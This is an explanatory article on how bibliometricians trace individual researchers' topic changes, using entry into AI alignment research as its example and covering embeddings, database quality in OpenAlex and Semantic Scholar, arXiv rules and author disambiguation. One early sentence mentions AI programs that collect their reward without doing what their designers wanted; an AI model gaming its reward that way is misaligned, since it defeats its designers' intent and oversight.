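# Measuring how individual researchers change topic, from publication and forum records

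## What a topic trajectory is

A topic trajectory is the sequence of topics that one researcher worked on, ordered by date and inferred from signed, dated documents. The methods for building one come mostly from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publication records, and bibliometricians have tried them on physicists, chemists and computer scientists. The methods also suit the newer question of how people enter AI alignment, the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend. Alignment is an awkward case because much of the work appears on web forums and company blogs before it appears in a paper, or never becomes a paper.

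Dana Kim, an invented researcher, starts publishing in 2015 on reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by rewarding them for good results. In 2020 she begins posting on the forum LessWrong about programs that collect their reward without doing what their designers wanted. Her first alignment paper comes out in 2022 and more follow, but she keeps publishing on reinforcement learning throughout. Someone who reads only her papers will say she moved into alignment in 2022, and someone who also reads her posts will say 2020. One could also fairly say that she never moved, since she never stopped working on reinforcement learning.

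LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning where many people post alignment work. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a more selective site that shares LessWrong's database, and its vetted members can promote LessWrong posts to it, according to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Some AI companies also run research blogs. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* contains notes and early findings that the team does not think warrant full publication, and OpenAI introduced its blog in *Hello World* as a kind of lab notebook.

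### From documents to a trajectory

To answer the question about Kim, an analyst collects documents she may have written, decides which are hers, assigns each a position based on its subject, and compares the positions across periods. A mistake at any step affects the answer.

A researcher's papers are easy to collect because large bibliographic databases list them. Her forum posts need a separate search because those databases leave out most forum writing.

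It is hard to decide which documents are hers because many people publish as D. Kim. To tell them apart, databases give each author an identifier, and the set of works under one identifier is an author profile. If Kim's profile also holds papers by another D. Kim, who studies proteins, her trajectory will show a move into biology that she never made. If the database instead opened a new profile when she changed employer, just before her first alignment paper, she will appear as two authors. One published on reinforcement learning and then stopped, and the other worked on both reinforcement learning and alignment from the start, so neither profile shows her move into alignment. Her LessWrong account may not carry her name.

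The next step is to give each document a position, usually with an embedding. This is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Donner and Blümel (2024), in *Towards a valid bibliometric measure of epistemic breadth of researchers*, fed each paper's title and abstract to SPECTER, a language model for scientific text, and treated the resulting list as the paper's coordinates in a "knowledge space". They compared two papers by cosine similarity. If each list is pictured as an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows.

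A toy embedding has two numbers per paper, one for how much it concerns learning from reward and one for how much it concerns human oversight. Papers at (4, 1) and (8, 2) point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1 even though the second vector is twice as long. A paper at (1, 4) is more about oversight, and its cosine similarity to the paper at (4, 1) is 8/17, or about 0.47. Real embeddings have far more numbers, and no single number has a meaning that a person could name.

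Topic has to be measured separately from the journal or conference where a paper appears, because researchers change venue without changing subject. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, the share of their papers at general machine learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points. Jurgens had a language model judge each paper's topic from its title and abstract, with the venue hidden, and found that changing conventions about where to publish explained more of the movement than changing topics did. An analyst who used conference as a proxy for topic would have mistaken what was largely a change of venue for a change of subject.

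The last step is to compare a researcher's topics over time. The simplest design compares the start of a career with its end. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, compared the topics of a physicist's first few papers with those of the last few. This measures how much the topics changed, but not when. To find out when, analysts build an author-year panel, a table with one row per researcher per year. Kim's row for 2022 might hold the number of papers she published, the share of them on alignment, and their average position in the topic space.

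In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a panel of 3.7 million computer science authors from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. They labelled each author in each active year with the subfield of most of that year's papers, and defined a move as a change of label from one active year to the next. They counted 918,862 moves, 54% of them into AI. When they checked 100 authors by hand, papers were correctly attributed for 96%, but they checked only whether one identifier combined different people, not whether one person had several identifiers.

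Kim would not appear among those moves because the panel has only three labels (AI, systems and theory), and her reinforcement learning and alignment papers would almost certainly all count as AI. Three labels are enough to follow migration between the large branches of computer science, as Lu and colleagues wanted to do. Tracking who enters alignment requires much narrower labels.

### Breadth, frequency, distance and entry

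Studies of how researchers change topic use many terms for overlapping but distinct ideas. Donner and Blümel found "cognitive mobility", "research topic switching" and "research portfolio diversification", among others, and noted that research groups seldom adopt each other's measures. Distinguishing four quantities clears up much of the confusion.

Breadth is how wide a range of subjects a body of work covers. Switching frequency is how often the subject changes from one paper to the next. Distance is how much two papers, or two periods of work, differ in subject. Entry is the first work on a topic the analyst named in advance, such as alignment. Three invented careers of six papers each show how careers can match on one of these measures and differ on another. R stands for reinforcement learning, A for alignment and C for coral ecology.

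| Papers in order | Topics | Switches | Distance | Entry into alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R R A A A | 2 | 1 | one short step | at the fourth paper |
| R A R R A R | 2 | 4 | four short steps, ending at the start | at the second paper |
| R R R C C C | 2 | 1 | one long step | never |

Every career in the table covers two topics, so a simple count gives them all the same breadth, even though the person who has worked on both reinforcement learning and corals has covered a wider range. Donner and Blümel avoid this problem by measuring breadth from the similarities among all of a researcher's papers, without a list of topics.

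Real careers also show that the frequency of topic switching can rise while breadth stays about the same. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They linked two papers by the same physicist whenever the papers shared a reference, and treated each dense cluster of linked papers as a topic. Physicists who started in the 1970s had about as many topics as those who started in the 1950s, but they switched more often between adjacent papers. The earlier physicists tended to stay with one topic for a long stretch and then leave it, while the later ones tended to work on several at once.

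Frequency doesn't measure distance. Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* that a move from acoustics to lasers and a move from statistics to machine learning each count as one switch, though the move to lasers is much longer. They therefore scored each scientist on both the share of papers that touched an area absent from the scientist's previous five papers and the average distance between each paper and those previous five. They needed both scores to identify a rare group who switched often but never far, and whose later papers drew up to 19% more citations than those of other scientists.

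Distance can be measured in two ways, as the R A R R A R career suggests. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, divides each author's papers into five-year blocks and compares the total length of the path through them with the straight-line distance from the first block to the last. An author who moves through many distant topics and then returns to the original one has a long path but a straight-line distance near zero.

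Unlike distance, entry into a field depends on a definition from outside the data. A researcher who goes from robotics to climate modelling may travel further than Kim without coming near alignment, and a general measure of distance can't show which of them has entered the field. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds such work, describes alignment research in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as work on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. A broad reading of this description includes an ordinary reinforcement learning paper on robots that knock things over, even if its author has never used the word "alignment". If Kim wrote such a paper in 2017, a broad definition puts her entry three years before her first post.

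### Adding a topic without leaving one

Researchers often take up a new topic without giving up an old one. Earlier studies had found scientists active in several topics continuously and at the same time, which is partly why Donner and Blümel chose to measure breadth rather than switching.

Two more invented researchers, Ortiz and Bauer, each publish four reinforcement learning papers a year. The next year, Ortiz drops the subject and publishes four alignment papers, while Bauer publishes the usual four and adds two on alignment. Both have entered alignment in the same year, but a panel that labels each year by its most common topic will record a move only for Ortiz, because most of Bauer's papers are still on reinforcement learning. Averaging the positions of each year's papers will show that Ortiz moved the whole way from reinforcement learning to alignment and Bauer moved a third of the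 way. Bauer's two alignment papers may matter as much to the field as any two of Ortiz's, and Bauer wrote them without reducing the old work.

So it helps to record which topics a researcher kept as well as which ones they began. This may matter more now. According to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), the entropy of scientists' work across fields, which increases as their papers spread more evenly, rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.71 in 2025. A single label per year describes more spread-out work less well, though the spread doesn't show that researchers worked on their old topics as much as before.

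### Why anyone wants such records

Funders have an interest in knowing who moved into alignment, when, and from where. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's call *The Alignment Project* invited applications from researchers in many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". It received more than 800 applications, and the first 60 grants went to projects in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other subjects. One of them, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. A list of grants shows who received the money. A trajectory would show whether the recipients had begun working on alignment before the grant and whether they were still writing about it five years later.

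Training programmes also keep records. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, reports in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. This figure covers their current jobs, but not what they worked on before or how much their research changed.

A count of alignment papers can't show whether researchers are changing topic, because it rises in the same way whether experienced researchers are changing direction or students are starting out in the field. The two cases call for different explanations and probably different policies. Even author-level data can combine them. The yearly inflow that Lu and colleagues report for each subfield includes both people who came from another subfield and people who published for the first time. However, their panel follows each author from the first paper on, so readers can separate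 the two groups, which they couldn't do with a yearly total of papers.

### What documents cannot show

Some alignment research never becomes public. In *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a member of the company's alignment team recalls finding more safety research there than expected when they joined, and no good place to publish it. Much of it was too short or informal for the main company blog, and most OpenAI researchers were not on LessWrong. The trajectory of someone doing that work would have shown a gap, or only older papers that were still going through peer review. In the comments, a Google DeepMind researcher explains that informal work there mostly goes straight to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Two people with identical interests can therefore have very different public records because they have different employers, and a sparser record does not necessarily mean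 weaker commitment.

A topic trajectory also doesn't show why a researcher changed topic. Yang and colleagues state that they do not know the reasons behind the behaviour in their data. They guess only that scientists whose habits changed abruptly did so on purpose, since most scientists' habits stay stable. Motives are even harder to infer in alignment because the field has attracted money and attention. A researcher might take it up out of worry about advanced AI or because a grant was open, or might continue the same experiments and describe them in new words. An embedding model can mistake that new description for a change of topic, because it works from the words in the abstract.

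A signed paper also does not show who did what. If Kim is the fifth of nine authors on an alignment paper, she may have conceived the idea or kept the training code running, as she did on her reinforcement learning papers. Donner and Blümel tried giving more weight to papers with short author lists on which the researcher's name came early, but this did not make their measure any better at identifying researchers known to have changed discipline. Some papers include statements of who contributed what. These come closer to the facts, although they too are the authors' own account. Without such a statement, Kim's first alignment paper shows when she became associated with the topic, but we can only guess at her share of the work.

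## What OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and other databases record

Analysts who build trajectories usually start from OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, two free databases that cover almost every discipline. The contents of both change over time, and both can mishandle preprints that later become conference papers, which are very common in machine learning. Smaller sources can fill some of the gaps.

### Where the records come from

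In *OpenAlex*, Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022) presented their database as an open replacement for Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue that Microsoft had discontinued. OpenAlex held 209 million works at the time. It takes many of its records from Crossref, where publishers register DOIs (permanent identifiers for documents), and others from repositories such as arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Titles usually come from the publisher. Software then merges copies of the same work, groups works by author and assigns topics, so author identifiers and topic labels are inferred and may be wrong.

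Semantic Scholar belongs to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. It collects records from publishers and repositories and extracts much of its data from the papers' PDFs. Its developers counted more than 200 million papers and 80 million authors in 2023.

A trajectory needs seven fields from these databases.

| Field | Use in a trajectory | OpenAlex | Semantic Scholar |
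|---|---|---|---|
| Author identifier | collects one person's papers | yes | yes |
| Date | puts papers in order | date of the main version | year, often the full date |
| Title | shortest description of the topic | yes | yes |
| Abstract | main text for measuring topic | for some works | for some works |
| References | link papers on related subjects | yes | yes |
| Topic label | rough position | four levels, from domain down to topic | broad field only |
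| Embedding | fine position | made for its search engine | SPECTER vectors, free to download |

Three of these fields need some care in OpenAlex. One is the abstract, which OpenAlex stores as a list of words with their positions, rather than as ordinary text, for legal reasons, according to its *Work object*. For example, "agents: 0, 4; that: 1; supervise: 2; other: 3" stands for "agents that supervise other agents". A few lines of code can put the words back in order.

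OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) and the posts published with it describe a classifier that assigns topics using the title, the abstract and the journal, among other things. A researcher's work may therefore get a new topic label when it appears in a new journal, even if it is the same kind of work as before. Jurgens avoided this confusion of venue with topic by hiding the venue.

OpenAlex has made 413 million embeddings, but 197 million of them are based on the title alone. If one of Kim's papers is embedded from six words and the next from two hundred, some of the distance between them will come from the difference in length. Analysts who want comparable embeddings can use Semantic Scholar's, which come from the same family of models that Donner and Blümel used, or compute their own from the titles and abstracts.

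### Licences, limits and prices

OpenAlex puts its data in the public domain under a CC0 licence, so anyone may copy and republish it. The whole database is free to download. The September 2026 release held about 626 million records, including works, authors and institutions, according to OpenAlex's *Snapshot*, and took up about 745 gigabytes compressed.

Few studies of individual researchers need all of that. They can instead use the API, a service that answers requests from a program. OpenAlex has charged for heavy use of the API since early 2026, but a free account includes $1 of use a day. In OpenAlex's *Example costs*, a thousand requests for lists of works cost $0.10, a thousand keyword searches cost $1 and a thousand PDFs cost $10. Looking up a single work by its identifier is free.

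Suppose an analyst wants all 200,000 papers by 5,000 researchers with 40 papers each. One request can name up to 100 authors and returns at most 100 papers, so the job takes about 2,000 requests and costs $0.20. The PDFs of the same papers, if OpenAlex had them all, would cost $2,000. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since a free key allows 30 requests a second, according to OpenAlex's *Authentication*. The key is also needed to retrieve more than 10,000 results from one query. Heavier users can buy extra credit in steps of $1 or take an annual plan. OpenAlex's *Pricing Overview* lists plans from $5,000 a year, and the $10,000 plan adds daily updates of the full database.

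Semantic Scholar's API is free but slower, because a free key has usually started with a limit of one request a second. Looking up the same 5,000 researchers, at one request each, would take about an hour and a half. Semantic Scholar also offers its papers, authors, citations and embeddings as bulk files, and the licence terms include crediting the source.

### What Walden changed

On 4 November 2025 OpenAlex switched to a complete rewrite of its software, codenamed Walden. At the launch, OpenAlex (2025) announced 190 million new works from thousands of repositories and from DataCite, which registers DOIs for datasets, software and other items that Crossref mostly doesn't handle.

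According to OpenAlex's *xpac*, the new records are generally of lower quality than the old ones, so the API leaves them out by default. The downloadable snapshot includes them. Meyer (2025), in *Walden snapshot available*, reported that the first such snapshot contained 463 million works, about 190 million more than an analyst would have got through the API's default settings at the time.

Nick Haupka of the Göttingen State and University Library (2026), in *Walden*, compared snapshots from September 2025 and February 2026 for works from 2018 to 2024. The number of journal articles rose by about 1%. Records whose main source was a repository rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, and those whose main source was a conference fell by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million.

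The missing conference papers may still be in OpenAlex under another type, because Haupka compared totals and did not match individual records. Over the same period, the number of records with no source type grew by 4.7 million. The count also covers only works with a DOI, and some leading machine learning conferences have published proceedings without DOIs. A real loss of that size would be a serious problem for anyone studying machine learning, where conferences matter more than journals. It is safer to retrieve all of a researcher's works and then pick out the conference papers, because a query restricted to conferences could miss papers that OpenAlex still has.

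The newer OpenAlex snapshot contains 16.5 million more references for articles from Elsevier, the largest publisher, and 15% more for those from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). OpenAlex credits better software for finding references in documents. The added references help for most purposes, but they can change a researcher's measured trajectory even if the researcher has done nothing new. Zeng and colleagues' method, for example, groups papers by shared references. It would find more links in the newer snapshot, and two topics in the old data might merge into one.

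OpenAlex's affiliation data has become less complete. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined 13.5 million journal articles from 25 publishers. In the September 2025 snapshot, 95% of articles from 2023 listed an institution that OpenAlex could identify, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. After Walden, the figures were 84% and 54%. For Elsevier articles from 2025, the figure was 6.3%. Jahn suspects that coverage fell partly because some publishers, including Elsevier, don't send affiliations to Crossref, and partly because something went wrong in the move to Walden, since older articles lost affiliations they previously had.

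The records still include authors' names, so a researcher's papers can still be found to trace a trajectory. But it is harder to see when someone joined an AI company, and harder for software to distinguish two people with the same name. The loss probably most affects people who enter alignment from fields such as medicine or economics, because their earlier work is more likely to be in commercial journals.

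OpenAlex repaired much of this in early 2026. It reports restoring institutions for about 20 million works. It also found about 3 million abstracts, for works from 2024 to 2026, that its software had collected but never passed on to the API. It reran the topic classifier on 1.27 million works that had gained an abstract, and cleared a backlog of 17.9 million works in the topic system. Data downloaded in late 2025 therefore lack some abstracts for the most recent years, where a new interest in alignment would show up. A new download of the same works may have different text and topic labels.

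### Why two snapshots of the same years differ

A database's record of a past year can keep changing long after the year ends. In *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, Yan Han (2026), a librarian at the University of Arizona, counted 7,951 works from the university for 2024 in a download from November 2025 and 9,492 in a download from May 2026, a rise of 19%.

Late arrivals explain little of it. Christos Petrou, replying in the same thread, said that records from leading journals are nearly complete after about two months, with a few exceptions such as IEEE. He thought it more likely that OpenAlex had added other kinds of work, such as books, or had become better at linking existing articles to the university. Better linking lets a search by institution find more papers even when none have been added to the database.

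Works also disappear. About 5% of the identifiers in Han's wider collection (15,425) were missing from the second download. When Han requested them individually, about 15% returned a record. Some of these works may have lost their link to Arizona while staying in the database. Others may be duplicates that OpenAlex had merged, because a request for a merged identifier leads to the surviving record, according to OpenAlex's *FAQ*. The snapshot includes a list of merged identifiers, so an analyst can separate merged works from deleted ones. The total number of records can also fall. September's release had about 23 million fewer than the June 2026 release, which had about 649 million.

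Changes inside a record are harder to notice. Summers (2025), in *Walden authorships*, found a paper whose author list had shrunk from 601 names to 100, and judged the longer list more accurate. This is only one case, but reports on large AI models often have hundreds of authors. If such a list were cut to its first 100 names, the researcher listed 340th would lose the paper from their record, while the number of works in the database stayed the same.

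For these reasons an analyst should take every year of a panel from one release, record its date and keep a copy. Someone who collected 2015–2023 last year and adds 2024–2026 today will find a jump between 2023 and 2024 that partly reflects the change of release. When updating a study, it is better to collect all the years again and check how many of the topic moves found earlier still appear.

### Smaller sources for machine learning authors

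Five other sources are useful for studying researchers who publish in machine learning. None can replace the two large databases, but each has information that those databases lack or often get wrong.

| Source | What it adds | Main weakness | Bulk download |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | an abstract for every paper and the date of every version | most authors appear only as names | yes, free for metadata |
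| DBLP | careful lists of computer science papers by venue and author | no abstracts | yes, the full database |
| OpenReview | submission dates and some rejected papers | covers only venues that use it | through an API, venue by venue |
| ORCID | works and jobs that researchers entered or approved themselves | many records are empty or out of date | yes, a yearly public file |
| Google Scholar | the widest coverage, including reports and theses | no statement of what it covers | no, and no API |

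DBLP is a computer science bibliography whose staff correct author pages by hand. It lists an arXiv preprint and its conference version as separate entries and marks the preprint as informal, so such pairs are easy to find. OpenReview runs the reviewing for several of the largest machine learning conferences. The ICLR conference makes its submissions public, including those it rejects, so a researcher's rejected first attempt at an alignment paper may be visible only there.

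ORCID is the closest thing to a researcher's own account of a career, but OpenAlex estimates that its data are right only about 95% of the time. OpenAlex also says that older versions of its own software spread the errors further because they treated all ORCID data as correct. Google Scholar is best for checking a few people by hand. For example, an analyst can compare the Google Scholar pages of 50 researchers with the main database to estimate how many papers the database is missing.

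### Duplicates, late dates and missing abstracts

If a database lists a preprint and its conference version as separate papers, the duplicate can create a false topic switch or hide a real one. Suppose Kim publishes three reinforcement learning papers and one alignment paper in 2022. The alignment paper appears on arXiv in February and at a conference in December, and the database counts it twice. Her alignment share for the year is then 40% (two of five papers) instead of 25% (one of four). A study that defines a topic switch as a share above one third would wrongly record one. Duplicates can also hide a change of topic. Yang and colleagues compared each paper with the author's previous five, so a conference paper will look similar to the author's earlier work if its own preprint is among those five.

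The rule is to merge two records if they share an arXiv identifier or DOI, or if they share most of their authors and have the same title, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The merged record keeps the earliest date and the fullest abstract. Authors sometimes change a title between versions, so pairs with different titles but almost identical abstracts are worth checking by hand.

*The publication date may be too late.* OpenAlex gives each work one publication date, that of the main version, and warns that other versions may be earlier. If Kim posts a paper in November 2022 and the conference publishes it in July 2023, the database may show 2023. That would date her entry into alignment a year late, and someone studying what prompted it would look at the wrong year's events.

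The analyst should date each paper by its earliest public version, which for most machine learning papers is the first arXiv version. The same rule must apply to both the researcher's old field and the new one. Otherwise, someone who moves from a field without preprints would have early papers dated by journal and later ones by arXiv, and the gap between them would look shorter than it was. arXiv's bulk data give the date of every version but only the latest abstract. If Kim added the word "alignment" to the abstract of her 2022 paper in 2024, the paper will seem to have used it from the start. For papers used to date a researcher's entry into a field, the analyst should read the first version.

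Some records have no abstract, especially those of older works. At one time OpenAlex had abstracts for over 60% of works from 2022 and for 45% of those from before 2000. Dropping papers without abstracts can hide a researcher's change of topic. If Kim's only alignment paper of 2022 has no abstract, dropping it lowers her alignment share for that year from one paper in four to none in three, and her entry into alignment is dated to her next alignment paper instead.

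For machine learning papers, the analyst looks for the abstract in arXiv, then Semantic Scholar, then OpenReview. If none has it, the analyst keeps the paper in the record, bases its position on its title, and marks it as title-only. The analyst can then repeat the calculation using only titles for every paper. A move that appears in both calculations probably doesn't depend on which abstracts were missing.

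### The arXiv limit of October 2026

Many dates and abstracts come from arXiv, so a change in its rules can affect a whole panel. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026) announced the limit as a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, because AI tools had made papers much faster to produce and the volunteers who check them could not keep up. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

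Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew faster still, more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026) gives the sixfold rise for computer science as a whole. That can't be right, because computer science already made up more than a third of submissions in 2024, and six times a third of the September 2024 total is more than arXiv received from all fields in September 2026.

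The limit has not reduced total submissions so far. They reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One reason may be that the rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its co-authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. The head of a big laboratory can still be a co-author of thirty new papers in a month if students submit them.

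arXiv's limit of two submissions a month most affects people who work alone or always submit for their co-authors. Someone who finishes five papers in December 2026 can post two that month, two in January and one in February, so three of the five count towards 2027. If the only alignment paper is among those three, the panel will date this person's entry into alignment a year late. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, as Avasthi notes, so a rejection can delay the next paper. arXiv's metadata name the submitter, so an analyst can find people who reach two papers in a month and check their papers against OpenReview or their own websites.

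The growth before the limit probably distorts yearly counts more than the limit does. A rule such as "two alignment papers in one year" was harder to meet in 2016 than it is now. Someone who wrote four papers in 2024, one of them on alignment, and eight in 2026, two of them on alignment, meets the rule only in 2026, although alignment made up 25% of their papers in both years. Shares are therefore worth recording alongside counts, because they show that this person's attention did not shift.

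Earlier rule changes also affected the series. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. Moderators had previously accepted them at their discretion, according to The Decoder. A researcher whose first work on alignment is a position paper will therefore appear on arXiv later than under the 2024 rules, or not at all. In January 2026, Gault reports, arXiv also began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address had been enough before. This requirement is harder to meet for a newcomer whose only earlier writing is on a forum than for a professor changing fields, who has probably posted on arXiv for years.

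## How databases decide which papers belong to one person

When a database adds a paper by D. Kim, software has to work out which D. Kim wrote it. This task is called author disambiguation. Each name on a paper is called a signature, so a paper with five authors has five signatures. Most systems first group signatures with similar names. They then estimate how likely it is that each pair of signatures in a group belongs to the same person, and use those estimates to group the signatures by person.

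Semantic Scholar's system, S2AND, is a good detailed example because its developers released the code, the trained model and the test data. Subramanian, King and colleagues (2021) designed it to replace an older set of hand-written rules.

### Blocking, scoring and clustering

The first step, blocking, reduces the number of signature pairs to compare. A million signatures make about 500 billion pairs, but about 50 million if they are split into 10,000 groups of 100 and compared only within each group. S2AND puts two signatures in the same group, or block, if the surname and first initial match, so "Dana Kim", "D. Kim" and "David Kim" all go into one block. Later steps can separate people within a block, but they can't join signatures from different blocks. If Dana Kim changes her surname to Larsen, she will have two profiles, however much her old and new papers have in common. Subramanian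 and colleagues list recovering from blocking errors among the problems they did not fully solve.

Next, S2AND compares every pair of signatures in a block on names, affiliations, email addresses, co-authors, references, venue, year and text. Many of these comparisons use Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If Kim's co-authors are Lee, Osei and Park on one paper and Lee, Osei, Novak and Silva on another, the lists share two of five names, an overlap of 0.4. For text, S2AND uses the cosine similarity of SPECTER embeddings, as Donner and Blümel did to measure topic. It also counts how many people in Semantic Scholar have the same name, because a match on a rare name is much better evidence than a match on D. Kim.

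A classifier turns these comparisons into a probability that one person wrote both papers. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees whose outputs add up to a score. The developers trained it on pairs from eight older datasets, already labeled as the work of one person or two, taking at most 100,000 pairs from each. In some datasets the labels came from researchers claiming their own papers, and in others from annotators searching the web. The developers' checks found mistakes in every dataset, and they dropped any pair on which two datasets disagreed.

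The developers also constrained the classifier so that, all else being equal, a longer gap between two papers can only lower the probability that they have the same author. Because the classifier relied too heavily on names, they combined it with a second one that isn't given the author's own name.

The last step is clustering. Suppose a block holds four papers under the name D. Kim: two on reinforcement learning, one on alignment and one on proteins. Each invented figure below is a distance, the probability that two papers have different authors.

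| | Reinforcement 2 | Alignment | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement 2 | | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Alignment | | | 0.80 |

The software starts with each paper in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, until no two are closer than a set threshold, here 0.45. It joins the two reinforcement learning papers first. The alignment paper's average distance from that pair is (0.50 + 0.30)/2 = 0.40, so the software adds it to their cluster. The protein paper's average distance from those three is 0.88, so the software leaves it out, and Kim's profile is correct.

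With a threshold of 0.35, the alignment paper would have ended up in its own profile. The same would have happened at 0.45 if the software had used the largest distance between two clusters (0.50) instead of the average. S2AND uses the average, and its developers chose the threshold by testing values on blocks they had kept out of the training data.

### Precision, recall and B-cubed

To test such a system, an evaluator compares its profiles with a set of papers whose authors are known. Two kinds of score are common. Pairwise scores count pairs of papers:

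- Pairwise precision is the share of the pairs in the same profile that really have the same author.
- Pairwise recall is the share of the pairs with the same author that are in the same profile.

B-cubed scoring instead calculates precision and recall for each paper, then averages each measure over all papers. A paper's precision is the share of papers in its profile that its author wrote, and its recall is the share of its author's papers that its profile contains.

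Suppose Dana Kim wrote papers 1 to 3 on reinforcement learning and paper 4 on alignment, and another D. Kim wrote papers 5 and 6 on proteins. The database puts papers 1 to 3 in one profile and papers 4 to 6 in another.

Each profile contains three pairs, and four of the six are correct (1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 5–6), so pairwise precision is 4/6, or 0.67. Dana Kim's four papers make six true pairs and the other Kim's two papers make one, so pairwise recall is 4/7, or 0.57. For B-cubed precision, papers 1, 2 and 3 score 1 each, paper 4 scores 1/3, and papers 5 and 6 score 2/3 each, an average of 0.78. For B-cubed recall, papers 1, 2 and 3 score 3/4 each, paper 4 scores 1/4, and papers 5 and 6 score 1 each, an average of 0.75.

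The table compares this result with two other ways of getting the same six papers wrong.

| Profiles | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 / 4 5 6 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 1 2 3 / 4 / 5 6 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Splitting lowers recall and merging lowers precision. Evaluators often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean. For the first row, the pairwise F1 is 0.62 and the B-cubed F1 is 0.76. Subramanian and colleagues instead calculate F1 for each paper and then average, which would give a B-cubed F1 of 0.74 for that row, so scores from different studies may not be strictly comparable.

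Pairwise scores give most weight to prolific authors, because the number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of papers. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, give an example in which merging five papers by one person with three by another creates 15 false pairs. B-cubed is less sensitive to this, but neither kind of F1 score shows whether a system mostly splits one person's papers or mostly merges different people's. They therefore propose reporting separately how many people each profile mixes and how many profiles each person is spread over.

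Cappelli and colleagues also argue for putting precision first, because a merged profile is usually harder to repair than a split one. This makes sense for a library catalogue but less sense for studying changes of topic. In the second row of the table, precision is perfect, but Kim's move doesn't show because her only alignment paper is in a profile by itself.

None of these scores depends on which paper is misplaced, either. If the database had misplaced paper 2 instead of paper 4, every number in the first row would be the same, but Kim's profile would still show her move into alignment.

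### S2AND's results

Subramanian and colleagues tested S2AND on seven of the datasets, each time leaving the test dataset out of the training data. Its average B-cubed F1 was 0.900, compared with 0.784 for the rules Semantic Scholar then used, so S2AND removed more than half of the error.

The average combines very different results. S2AND scored 0.963 on a set of mathematics papers but only 0.710 on Aminer, a set of Chinese names. On KISTI, a set of computer science authors, it scored 0.943, while the old rules had already scored 0.934. Most of the improvement therefore came from outside computer science, the field where alignment researchers usually publish. Both systems did worse on large blocks, which come from common names such as D. Kim, than on small ones.

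The developers also removed one kind of evidence at a time to see how much the average score fell.

| Evidence removed | Fall in B-cubed F1 |
|---|---|
| SPECTER embedding of title and abstract | 0.021 |
| Affiliation | 0.020 |
| How common the name is | 0.019 |
| Co-authors | 0.017 |
| References | 0.005 |
| Email address | 0.004 |
| Words in the title | 0.003 |
| Venue and journal | 0.003 |
| Year | 0.001 |

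The score fell only slightly in each case because the remaining evidence made up for much of what was missing. For example, without the title words, the embedding still contains information from the title. Changing the clustering rule to use the largest distance between clusters instead of the average had a bigger effect than any of these, lowering the score by 0.058.

Semantic Scholar began using the model on its site, according to the README for the code, also titled *S2AND*. For the live version, the developers added rules that stop people with incompatible first names, such as John and James, from sharing a profile. They also trained the model on records with some fields deleted at random, because real records often lack an affiliation or an abstract. The 2021 scores are for the research version, so they are only a rough guide to the accuracy of Semantic Scholar's profiles today.

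Newer research systems use language models more, and some need only names, titles and abstracts. This helps when affiliations are missing, but the result then depends more on whether a person's papers resemble each other.

### OpenAlex's six signals

OpenAlex also groups similar names before it compares them, using a key such as "j priem", according to OpenAlex's *Authors Overview*. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists the six signals it then weighs:

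- similarity of the names
- shared co-authors
- institutions
- whether the papers form a coherent set of topics
- citation patterns, including self-citation and shared references
- ORCID, if the paper has one

Topical coherence separates two people with the same name if they write about unrelated subjects, such as nineteenth-century ketchup production and weasel migration in OpenAlex's example. It could also split the profile of one person who switched from the first subject to the second.

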